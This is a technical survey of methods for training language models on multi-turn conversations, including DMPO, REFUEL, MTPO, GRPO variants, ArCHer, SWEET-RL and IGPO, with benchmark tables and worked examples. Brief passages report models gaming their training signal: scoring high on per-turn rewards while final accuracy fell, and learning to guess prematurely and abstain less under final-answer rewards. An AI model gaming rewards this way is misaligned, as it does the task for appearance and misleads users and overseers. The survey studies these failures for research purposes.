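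Their method, DMPO, changes the penalty in the original objective. The new penalty compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, whereas DPO's compares their choices in each state. A policy's occupancy measure is a single probability distribution over all state-action pairs. It records how often the policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, with the weight of each successive turn multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Because it is a single distribution, it needs only one normaliser, which is the same for every state.

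That constant still enters once per turn, so a five-turn conversation contains more of it than a three-turn one. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's total reward by the sum of its discount weights, and the constant finally cancels. The loss looks like the naive one, except that the log-ratio at turn t, counted from 0, in a conversation of T turns has the weight

φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

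With γ = 0.5 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. The first reply counts most because it affects every state that follows.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. Each history contains the one before it, so a policy can't freely choose how often it visits each state, and the ideal occupancy measure may be unreachable. They describe the loss as a good approximation. Dividing by length also means that the method compares something closer to average reward rather than total reward.

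The DMPO experiments used agent tasks rather than chat. The models had to buy a product on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), do school science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld) and do household chores in another (ALFWorld). Expert recordings served as the preferred sequences and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. When the rejected attempts included repetitive or meaningless text, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, mostly by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rewards for Llama 2 7B with cleaner rejected attempts were as follows.

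| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | .631 | .568 | .560 |
| PPO, a standard RL algorithm | .642 | .594 | .517 |
| Repeated rounds of exploration and DPO | .698 | .685 | .611 |
| DMPO | .701 | .724 | .617 |

On two of the three tests, ordinary DPO improves on SFT nearly as much as DMPO does, so most of the improvement comes from learning from preferences rather than from DMPO's corrected loss. The corrected loss helps more when the preferred and rejected attempts differ in length. In a separate experiment, DPO's results fell quickly as the rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO's remained stable.

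### Conversations that take the wrong course

Length differences are built into the task that Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, chose. An assistant with software tools has to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail or explain that no available tool can do the job. Jung and colleagues made their pairs automatically by matching a request with the course of a conversation that suits a different request:

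- If the request lacks a detail, the preferred conversation asks for it and then calls the tool. The rejected one calls the tool at once with an invented value.
- If the request is complete, the preferred conversation calls the tool at once, and the rejected one first asks needless questions.
- If no tool fits, the preferred conversation declines, and the rejected one calls a tool anyway.

This gave 16,794 pairs without human labelling. The user's messages also differ within a pair, because the user answers whatever the assistant asks. The two conversations therefore share only the opening request and the list of tools. The loss excludes the user's tokens.

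Where a detail is missing, the preferred conversation is always longer, averaging 4.1 turns compared with 2.8 for the rejected one. Where no tool fits, it is always shorter, averaging 1.0 turns compared with 2.3. DMPO's weights do not remove this imbalance. In the example above, they add up to 1.57 for three turns but 1 for a single turn, so the longer conversation tends to have the larger total. The model then appears to have learned to ask for missing details, when the total is larger only because there are more turns. Jung and colleagues divide the weights by their sum and also subtract a fixed margin, so that the preferred conversation has to score clearly higher.

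The reported improvements over the baseline were 44 per cent in gathering missing information and 9.6 per cent in declining unsuitable requests, which brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model close to GPT-4o. In a control experiment, further SFT on only the preferred conversations also improved asking and declining, but performance on making tool calls dropped by 45 per cent. Preference training on the same conversations, even without the changes to the weights and the margin, brought similar gains and avoided the drop. A model that sees only good examples of asking can learn to ask even when it should not, and pairs in which asking is the mistake correct this.

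### Luck in the user's reply

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, took a closer look at what fails to cancel. They replaced the reward of a single turn with the value of a state, meaning the reward the best policy can expect from there on, less the penalty for leaving the reference model. Most of the terms that depend on the state then cancel between one turn and the next. The value of the shared opening cancels between the two conversations, and one sum remains:

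[V(h₂) − expected V(h₂)] + … + [V(hₙ) − expected V(hₙ)]

Each bracket measures luck, the difference between the value of the state the conversation reached and the average value of the states the model's reply could have led to. Suppose the model asks a sensible question. Half of all users would supply the missing fact, leading to a state worth 1.0, and half would ignore the question, leading to a state worth 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the user's response puts each conversation 0.4 above or below average. The naive loss attributes that 0.4 to the model's replies.

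If the other side always reacts in the same way to the same history, every bracket is zero and the simple sum of log-ratios is exact. Xiong and colleagues worked in such a setting, where models solved maths problems by writing Python code and the "user" was the program that ran the code and returned the output. For each problem, a model produced 30 solutions of up to six rounds. They paired a solution whose final answer was correct with one whose answer was wrong, trained on the pairs, and repeated the procedure twice with fresh solutions. They masked the program's messages. They also derived a multi-turn version of KTO, a method that labels single examples as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs.

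The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training | Gemma 1.1 7B, GSM8K | Gemma 1.1 7B, MATH | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 51.0 |
| … then SFT on the model's own best solutions | 79.2 | 47.3 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| … then DPO without masking | 81.7 | 48.9 | 85.2 | 53.1 |
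| … then multi-turn DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 | 86.3 | 54.5 |
| … then multi-turn KTO | 82.1 | 49.5 | 86.1 | 54.5 |

Masking raised scores by one or two points. Without it, the model also learns to predict program output, including long error messages caused by its own bad code. Updating the reference model after every round mattered more. When the researchers kept the original one throughout, Gemma 1.1 with multi-turn DPO reached only 79.9 and 48.0. They suspect that moving far from the original model is safe in maths because checking the final answer gives a fairly reliable reward. A reward for general chat is less accurate, so moving that far could do harm there.

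Preference training mainly made right answers more frequent and did not enable the models to solve new problems. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the models solved about the same number before and after training. Laban and colleagues found that models in sharded conversations mostly keep their ability but use it unreliably, and this kind of training might repair that fault. However, the messages between the model's turns came from a Python program. Xiong and colleagues say their loss is biased when a human or another language model writes those messages, and they leave that case to others.

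### Judging the finished conversation

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, studied conversations with an unpredictable partner. Their method, MTPO, collects feedback only once, on two finished conversations with the same starting point. They argue that ratings of single turns can mislead. A rater who sees only a clarifying question and an immediate answer can't tell which is better, because that depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Similarly, a car dealer who asks too high a price seems to make a mistake at that turn, but the price may be part of a successful strategy.

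MTPO first trains a preference model that takes two finished conversations and predicts which one the judge would prefer. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each conversation a single score, this model can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). MTPO then trains the policy against itself, aiming for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats on average. In each round, the policy produces pairs of conversations, and a second network, the *critic*, estimates how likely the policy is to win from each state. The update raises the probability of replies that improve those chances, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Shani and colleagues prove that this converges to the equilibrium when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

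For the main experiment, the researchers had Gemini write conversations between a teacher and a student, and trained small T5 models to play the two roles. The student might prefer discussion while the teacher prefers to lecture, and the teacher does not know the student's preference in advance. A large model acted as judge, comparing conversations against a description of good teaching. The researchers also trained teachers with ordinary RLHF on single turns, where the judge compared two replies by their likely effect on the conversation. They trained others with RLHF on whole conversations. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations to the second's.

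| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO against SFT | 91% | 96% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against whole-conversation RLHF | 71% | 86% |
| Whole-conversation against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |

(The figures are for the better of two variants of MTPO. The paper gives two slightly different values for one comparison.)

The last row isolates the effect of judging the whole conversation, which was small for the smaller model. Another baseline rated single replies by continuing the conversation after each of two candidates and comparing the endings. A smaller judge preferred MTPO to this baseline in 63 per cent of cases. Shani and colleagues explain that such ratings go out of date because they are based on how the model continued conversations before training.

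Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used in training, so the experiment tests whether the models learned to match Gemini's preferences about teaching. No human students took part. The second environment, a simulated car sale, had an objective measure of success, the price. Using a reward model or preference model learned from data, MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6 and RLHF reached 53.2. Ordinary RL trained on the actual price reached 58.4.

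### REFUEL: two futures from one history

MTPO needs a critic, often another large network that takes up memory and can make training unstable. REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose in *Regressing the Relative Future*, does without one. It goes back to pairs of replies with a shared history, so that the normaliser cancels as in DPO, but it judges each reply by how the conversation ends. One round works as follows:

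1. Draw a conversation length of one to five turns, and one turn t within it.
2. Let the current model talk to a simulated user up to that turn. This gives the history hₜ.
3. Generate two replies to hₜ, a and a′.
4. Continue both conversations to the end with the same model and the same simulated user.
5. Have a reward model score the two complete conversations. Call the scores R and R′.
6. Train the model to reduce

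( (1/η) · { log [π(a | hₜ) / π_k(a | hₜ)] − log [π(a′ | hₜ) / π_k(a′ | hₜ)] } − (R − R′) )²

Here π_k is the model at the start of round k, and η sets the step size. The method does this for a dataset of opening messages, then starts the next round with new conversations from the updated model. Because the histories come from the current model, the training data reflect its behaviour as it changes.

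Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs and gives no other details. Reply a is a question about how fast he works and whether any melt, and reply a′ is a number based on an assumed rate. The completed conversations score 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, so R − R′ = 0.6. Let η be 0.5. At the start π equals π_k, so both log-ratios are 0 and the squared error is 0.36. If a training step raises the first log-ratio to 0.1 and lowers the second to −0.1, the term in braces is 0.2. Dividing it by η gives 0.4, and the error falls to (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The error reaches zero when the first log-ratio exceeds the second by 0.3. The probability of the question relative to the guess has then risen by a factor of e⁰·³ ≈ 1.35, for example from half as likely as the guess to about two thirds as likely.

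In another run, the simulated user might ignore the question, so the first conversation scores only 0.1 and the difference is −0.1. A least-squares fit to both runs gives their average, 0.25. REFUEL thus reduces the effect of the luck that biases multi-turn DPO, because the user's good and bad reactions average out, leaving the expected difference between the replies. DPO would record only that each reply won once, and would find no preference between them. In practice, an identical pair of replies hardly ever occurs twice, so the averaging has to work across similar situations.

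Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far REFUEL can fall short of another policy. The bound grows in proportion to the number of turns, whereas Ross and Bagnell's worst case for imitation grows with the square of that number. But the bound assumes that the training conversations cover the states the other policy would reach, and the constant that measures this coverage may be very large in long dialogues.

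They trained Llama 3 8B for two rounds, with Llama 3.1 70B as the simulated user. GPT-4 then compared the resulting conversations with those of the original Llama 3 8B on 500 opening messages. The table shows win rates in per cent, so 50 means no improvement. REBEL is an earlier single-turn method by some of the same researchers that uses the same kind of regression.

| Model or training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
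|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last reply, recorded histories and replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, last reply, recorded histories, own replies | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, last reply, own histories | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL, last reply, own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn, recorded histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
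| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The three DPO rows differ only in the data. Using the model's own replies instead of recorded ones gained nearly 6 points, and using its own histories as well gained another 2. Switching from REBEL, applied to the last reply, to REFUEL, which trains any turn for its long-term result, added a further 2.4 points. All the gains over the original model are modest, and REFUEL's advantage appears only from the third turn.

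Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model beats the 70-billion-parameter one in long dialogues. It leads by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5, but the larger model is well ahead at the first three turns and on average. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smaller model's leads could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer release of the same size, comes within about a point of REFUEL's average without that training. GPT-4 judged the general quality of the replies, which is weak evidence of whether a model can drop a premature answer when a new fact arrives.

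In a second test, the user's messages came from existing datasets and did not react to the model. On Anthropic's dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and the best version of REBEL won 80.2. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, REFUEL won 79.6 per cent and REBEL 73.4. A model trained at any turn from recorded histories won only 34.4 per cent on UltraInteract, so training the earlier turns isn't enough if the model didn't generate the histories itself. The researchers left PPO out of both tests because of its memory needs, so the results don't show whether REFUEL matches RL with a critic.

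### Successors in 2025 and 2026

A preference between two long conversations gives little information about which reply made the difference. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) lists this coarse supervision as the main weakness of DPO on whole sequences, though the loss is stable and needs no reward model. The problem may be smaller when the sequence consists of one kind of action, as in *TO-GATE* (2025), where one model asks clarifying questions of another that plays a person with particular tastes. The questioner tries out different sequences of questions, and DPO then trains it on pairs of better and worse sequences.

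REFUEL narrows the comparison to one reply at a time, but has to generate two conversations for each training example. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises this requirement and argues that collecting preferences between long conversations is often impractical at all. It separates the choice of a reply from the generation of its tokens, and shows that improving token generation also improves the policy for the whole conversation. Developers can then use an ordinary single-turn RL algorithm on batches of collected conversations, without a special multi-turn loss.

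*DRIFT* (2026) uses weighted SFT instead of training on pairs. The reference model attempts each problem several times. Whenever an answer is wrong, a script adds the same short message and the model tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Each conversation gets a score that takes its length into account, and a weight that makes the sample resemble the output of the optimal policy. In the closed-form solution behind DPO, such a weight would be proportional to exp(r/β). The model then trains on the weighted conversations. Since all the generation happens beforehand, this is much simpler to run than REFUEL. But weighting can only favour conversations that the reference model has produced, so if that model never abandons a wrong answer in any of its attempts, the training data will contain no examples of doing so.

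## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

DRIFT reweights conversations that the reference model produced before training began. In RL, the model keeps producing new conversations as it changes, so a behaviour that was rare at first can become common once it scores better. MTPO also does this, using a preference model to judge the conversations. Most RL on conversations is simpler and gives each conversation a numerical score.

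### One training step

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied RL directly to sharded conversations. Its method, RLAAR, starts from a maths or coding problem already cut into shards. A script reveals one shard per turn, and the current model replies to each. The model goes through each problem four times, producing four conversations, or *rollouts*, which differ because it samples its tokens at random.

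A verifier then checks the last reply of each rollout by comparing it with the known answer or running the code on test cases. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the better rollouts and lowers it in the worse ones. Such algorithms normally mask the other side's messages, as SFT does. The updated model then generates new rollouts for the next step. Other methods replace the script with a user simulator, which can answer the model's questions but may not behave like a real user.

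In early RL for chatbots, the model received a recorded history and wrote the next reply, and a reward model scored only that reply. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), went part of the way towards training on full conversations. The training software added Sparrow's replies to a store of dialogues, each up to 12 messages long, and drew histories from that store for later training. Sparrow also wrote some of the user's messages. It therefore trained on histories it had helped to write, which reduces covariate shift, but each message still had its own reward. A clarifying question received only the reward models' score for the question itself, whereas in RLAAR it receives the score of the final answer.

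### The GRPO objective

RLAAR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for maths problems. The older algorithm PPO trains a critic to estimate what score to expect. GRPO does without a critic and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If G rollouts have scores r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

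where std is the standard deviation. GRPO then maximises the average, over all rollouts and all the tokens the model wrote in them, of

min( w · Aᵢ , clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

minus the familiar penalty β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here w is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. It starts at 1 and changes as training makes several updates from the same batch. The clip function keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as probable as before, and a token with a negative advantage brings none once it has fallen to 0.8 times. This keeps any one batch from changing the model too much.

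Suppose the snowball problem arrives in three messages: the question with its target of 60, the rate of 20 an hour, and the melting. Four rollouts might go like this:

| Rollout | Reply to the question | Reply to the rate | Reply to the melting | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how fast Jay works | 3 hours | Starts again: 5 hours | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Guesses 6 hours | 3 hours | Adjusts the old answer: 4.2 hours | 0 | −1 |
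| 3 | Asks how fast Jay works | Asks whether any melt | Right method, wrong division: 6 hours | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Guesses 6 hours | 3 hours | Starts again: 5 hours | 1 | +1 |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. This works well for the last reply, where training encourages starting again and discourages adjusting the old answer, but badly for the earlier replies. Training discourages the two sensible questions in rollout 3 because of a slip in the last line, and it encourages the baseless guess at the start of rollout 4.

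Asking first led to one success and one failure, and so did guessing. The updates roughly cancel, so the model learns nothing from this group about which opening is better. If asking does lead to more correct answers, the difference would emerge over many groups, but that could take a lot of rollouts.

### Working out which turn helped

This is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets worse as conversations get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject. It compares single answers to maths problems, which run from about 500 to 30,000 tokens, with software agents' tasks, which often take 10 to 100 turns and more than 100,000 tokens. One wrong step at turn 3 can give dozens of correct later steps a negative advantage. Most sharded conversations have only three to five turns, so the problem is milder there, but the snowball example shows that three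 turns are enough to cause it.

According to Zhang, one can measure what a reply contributed by restoring the exact situation before it, trying the reply and an alternative, and continuing both in the same way. REFUEL's paired continuations come close to this, but most other methods use an estimate that takes less computation and may be wrong.

ArCHer, by Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), trains a critic that estimates the value of whole replies. Q(h, a) is the total reward expected if the model gives reply a to history h and then continues with its current policy. V(h) is the average of Q(h, a) over the replies the model might give. Training moves Q(h, a) towards r + γ · V(h′), where r is any immediate reward, h′ is the history after the user's next message and γ is a discount factor. This passes information about the final result back one turn at a time.

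The difference Q − V then serves as the reward for the tokens within the reply. Suppose the model solves the snowball problem 50 per cent of the time overall, but 70 per cent of the time after asking for the rate. The question then has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, even in a rollout that later fails because of bad arithmetic.

The critic can also learn from old conversations, which PPO has to discard. In a game of Twenty Questions, where the model had to guess a hidden word from 157 possibilities and lost a point for each turn without the right guess, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper's claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from this comparison, so it rests on one game and a fairly low score. ArCHer also reached better final results than the other methods on four of five tasks and matched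 the best of them on the fifth, a simple detective game. Most of these experiments used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters.

ArCHer needs no extra labels, only a reward from the task. However, it requires training a second set of networks, and their estimates are poor early in training. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies the same idea to PPO by having the critic estimate values for each turn instead of each token.

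**A critic that sees the solution.** A critic could judge a question better if it knew what the user was going to say. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave their critic the reference solution, which the model being trained never sees. They tested this on two kinds of collaboration with a simulated user. In one, the model had up to ten rounds to find out what a Python function should do and write it, and the function then had to pass ten hidden tests. In the other, the model had to reproduce a web page.

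The critic for the programming task is a language model. It scores a reply by averaging, over the reply's tokens, the log-ratio of its own probability for each token to that of a frozen copy. The researchers trained it on pairs of conversations, one more successful than the other, so that the turn scores add up to a higher total for the better conversation. To train the chat model, they drew 16 candidate replies at each turn, had the critic rank them, and ran standard DPO on pairs from the top and bottom halves. All the histories came from recorded conversations rather than fresh rollouts, so the method is a hybrid of RL and preference training.

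| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after | Programs passing all tests (%) | Web pages closer to the target than GPT-4o's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| SFT on successful conversations | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |

When the critic had no reference solution, the success rate on programs fell to 31.2 per cent, below that of multi-turn DPO. SWEET-RL also did worse than multi-turn DPO with only 3,000 training samples, because the critic needs more data to become reliable. The method requires a known solution for every training task, which sharded benchmarks provide but most real conversations lack.

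**Rewards along the way.** Some tasks offer a score before the end. When a model searches an encyclopedia before answering, for instance, a program can check whether the search worked. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, asked whether it matters where such rewards go. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search once and then answer a trivia question. One version of GRPO added the search rewards to the final score and gave every token the same total advantage. Their own version, MT-GRPO, computed a separate advantage for each turn. With two turns, these are

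A(turn 1) = A(search) + α · A(answer)
A(turn 2) = A(answer)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the final result the search gets credit for. A bad search therefore no longer lowers the advantage of a good answer. With the merged reward, 33 per cent of answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 50 per cent for MT-GRPO. Both versions used the same reward signals, so this is good evidence that their placement matters. A third version, with a reward only for the final answer, scored 0 on both searching and answering. Its training had evidently collapsed, so it makes a poor baseline.

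MT-GRPO needs far more computation in longer conversations. It samples G alternatives at every turn except the last, which makes G^(K−1) rollouts for K turns, or 256 with four alternatives and five turns. All the rollouts must also have the same number of turns. For searches of up to four turns, the researchers therefore switched to PPO and had a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade each turn. Across seven sets of questions, PPO answered 44.7 per cent correctly with these grades and 43.2 per cent with only a final reward. This gain is much smaller, perhaps because PPO's critic already spreads credit over the turns.

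The same experiments show a danger of rewarding single turns. When the researchers split each rollout into one-turn examples and trained on those with turn-level rewards, accuracy fell to 29.3 per cent, though the turn-level rewards were often high. The model had learned to score well on individual turns while getting the final answer wrong more often. A chatbot rewarded for each good question could likewise learn to keep asking questions and never complete the task.

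**Information gained per turn.** Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, derive a reward for each turn from the model itself. After every search, their method, IGPO, computes how probable the model now finds the correct answer. The reward is the change since the previous turn:

r(turn t) = log π(correct answer | history up to turn t) − log π(correct answer | history up to turn t − 1)

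IGPO averages the logarithms over the answer's tokens so that long answers don't count more. Suppose the correct answer is a single token with a probability of 0.05 before any search, 0.20 after the first and 0.10 after the second. The reward for the first search is log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. The reward for the second, which perhaps found a misleading page, is log(0.10/0.20) = −0.69. IGPO scales these rewards, combines them with the reward for the final answer, and credits each turn with its own reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones. Even if every rollout ends with a wrong answer, some searches will have raised the correct answer's probability more than others, so the model can still learn something.

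Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong baselines on seven sets of questions, especially for smaller models. In *TIPS*, Xie and colleagues used a related method that measures the probability of the right answer under a separate teacher model, and raised exact matches by 11.8 per cent relative to PPO. But StepSearch, an earlier method that also rewards information gain, answered only 37.3 per cent of questions correctly in tests by Wei and colleagues, less than PPO with a final reward alone.

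IGPO needs the correct answer to every training question in order to score each turn. *PAIR* (2026) criticises this dependence and proposes reading signs of correctness from the model's internal states instead. Sharded conversations add a second difficulty, because the user's news that the snowballs melt should make the correct answer more probable whatever the model has just said. Much of the gain would then come from the user. Comparing each turn only with the same turn in other rollouts would largely remove this effect if all rollouts receive the same shards in the same order. *A²TGPO* (2026) makes that kind of comparison, though for search agents.

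*InfoPO* deals with vague user requests more directly. It rewards a turn if the user's feedback on it measurably changes what the model does next, so a useful question gets some credit immediately. But the change can be for the worse, so this reward can't replace checking the final answer.

### What goes wrong

When a task is hard, most groups of rollouts give GRPO no learning signal. If all four rollouts in a group score 0, every advantage is zero. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success would fail all four about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Wang and colleagues call this advantage collapse and found it in a substantial share of groups, especially with smaller models. Larger groups make it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, but in dialogue each extra sample is a whole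 conversation.

Li, Chen and colleagues dealt with sparse rewards by starting with easy conversations. Their method, RLAAR, first trains on full prompts and records the average reward. It then moves to two shards, and adds another each time the recent average reaches a set fraction of the initial average. After five shards, it trains on a mix of all lengths. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. The sharded score is accuracy on sharded tasks as a percentage of accuracy when all the shards arrive in one message.

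| Fraction required to move on | Sharded score | Steps before the mixed stage |
|---|---|---|
| No RL training | 58.8 | – |
| Mixed lengths from the start | 63.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 65.6 | over 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 72.2 | 470 |
| 0.8 | 71.9 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 62.1 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 40.9 | 40 |

The gradual approach seems to help, but the runs also differ in length. Training stopped at most 100 steps into the mixed stage, so the run without a curriculum had about half as many steps as the one with a fraction of 0.8. Moving on too early left the model worse than before training. According to the paper, this was because the model passed through the levels too fast to learn from them.

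Training can also collapse. Wei and colleagues left GRPO out of one comparison because earlier work had found that it consistently crashed on the task. For PPO, they sometimes had to report the last version of the model before its collapse. In the SWEET-RL experiments, removing the division by reply length from the critic's scoring made the chat model's replies shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6 per cent.

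Several papers from 2026 try to make training more stable. *A²TGPO* adjusts how tightly it clips each turn according to how much information that turn brought, and keeps early and late turns on a similar scale. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* penalises steps that yield nothing new, such as invalid actions or repetitions. Both methods were tested on search, shopping or household tasks, so it is unclear how much they would help with people who reveal their requirements gradually.

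Another obstacle is that each training step needs new conversations, and both sides of them take time or money to produce. SWEET-RL uses recorded data for this reason. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in text-based worlds that a few demonstrations before RL speed up learning, and that under a fixed budget there is a best ratio of SFT to RL. RL was still necessary for good performance on new tasks. Rewards at every turn also sped up training, but needed separate tuning for each algorithm.

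Even when training runs smoothly, a reward for the final answer can teach the model to guess too early. The model usually can't tell whether the user has finished. If the current message is the last, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.2, while waiting earns nothing. If more messages follow, the guess isn't penalised directly. It may mislead the model later and lower the final score, but RL has to detect that effect through the same noisy signal as everything else.

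In RLAAR, training with a reward for correct answers only raised Qwen3-1.7B's sharded score from 58.8 to 64.3. But the model also became more inclined to guess when information was missing. When the researchers withheld some of the shards, the share of conversations in which it declined to answer fell from 23.0 to 17.4 per cent. The full method therefore adds a reward for abstention.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from RL mainly to keeping a long task going and recovering from errors. Single steps were not consistently better. This is encouraging because a model needs to recover after a premature answer. But the advantage over the untrained model shrank or even reversed when the agent had fewer turns, and a user may not have the patience for many corrections.

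### Where RL comes in the order of training

Developers usually use SFT, preference training and RL in sequence, and the sequence has changed quickly. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace these changes in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, which covers models whose developers have published their methods.

| Model | Date | Main stages after initial training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
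| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of SFT on the best-scored replies, then DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RL with verifiers |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | SFT, RL on reasoning, SFT on selected outputs, RL |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then RL on reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, then distillation into one |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |

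SFT still comes first in most of these recipes. DPO was the middle stage in 2024, but the survey's outlines of the 2026 models no longer list it separately. RL has grown from a finishing step into the main part of the process. Much of it concerns maths, code and agents with software tools, and the outlines do not show how much uses conversations with a simulated user.

The newest stage in the table, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, began with MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026. Developers first train a specialist for each field with SFT and RL. A single student model then generates its own rollouts, and for every token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers explain that RL on many fields at once had become expensive and that gains in one field worsened performance in another. With distillation, separate teams can train the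 specialists in parallel. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 do not use the method.

This kind of distillation was designed to merge skills, but it also addresses two problems of multi-turn training. The student trains on histories it generated itself, as in DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the expert. It also receives a signal at every token, so training doesn't have to divide a single final score among the turns. But if the teacher repeats a premature answer when given the student's flawed history, the student will learn to do the same.

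## Where the training signal comes from: simulated users, judges and real feedback

When a model trains on its own conversations, a script or another language model usually plays the user, and a program or a judge model scores the result. Flaws in either one carry over into the trained model. If the simulated user provides every fact unprompted, the model gets no practice in asking for them, and if the judge scores long answers higher, the model learns to write long ones. A better training algorithm doesn't correct these flaws, because it only helps the model reach a high score faster.

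### Scripts and simulated users

The simplest conversation partner is a script, as in RLAAR and DRIFT. It takes almost no compute, and every rollout in a group can receive the same information, which makes GRPO's comparisons between them fair. But a script can't answer questions. If the model asks how fast Jay makes snowballs, the next message may be about his sister. The model can learn from this to wait for information, but has little reason to learn to ask for it.

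REFUEL, MTPO, SWEET-RL and CollabLLM use a language model as the user instead, and CollabLLM simulates future turns to score a reply. A simulated user can get the facts of the task wrong, or get them right but behave unlike a person. Laban and colleagues checked the sharded test for the first failure by reading several hundred simulated conversations. They found errors by the simulated user or the other automatic components in less than 5 per cent, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2 per cent. On the second failure, they state that their conversations do not represent real ones between people and AI.

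In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to act as users. Like Parrot-Ask, their UserLM-8b learned to predict the user's messages, but from about 344,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. It also receives a summary of the user's goal, without details, and has learned when to end the conversation.

Ordinary chat models often fail to stay in role when they simulate users, and a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's multiple-choice question and asked the user for it. GPT-4o, playing the user, withheld the answer in only 39 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94 per cent for UserLM-8b.

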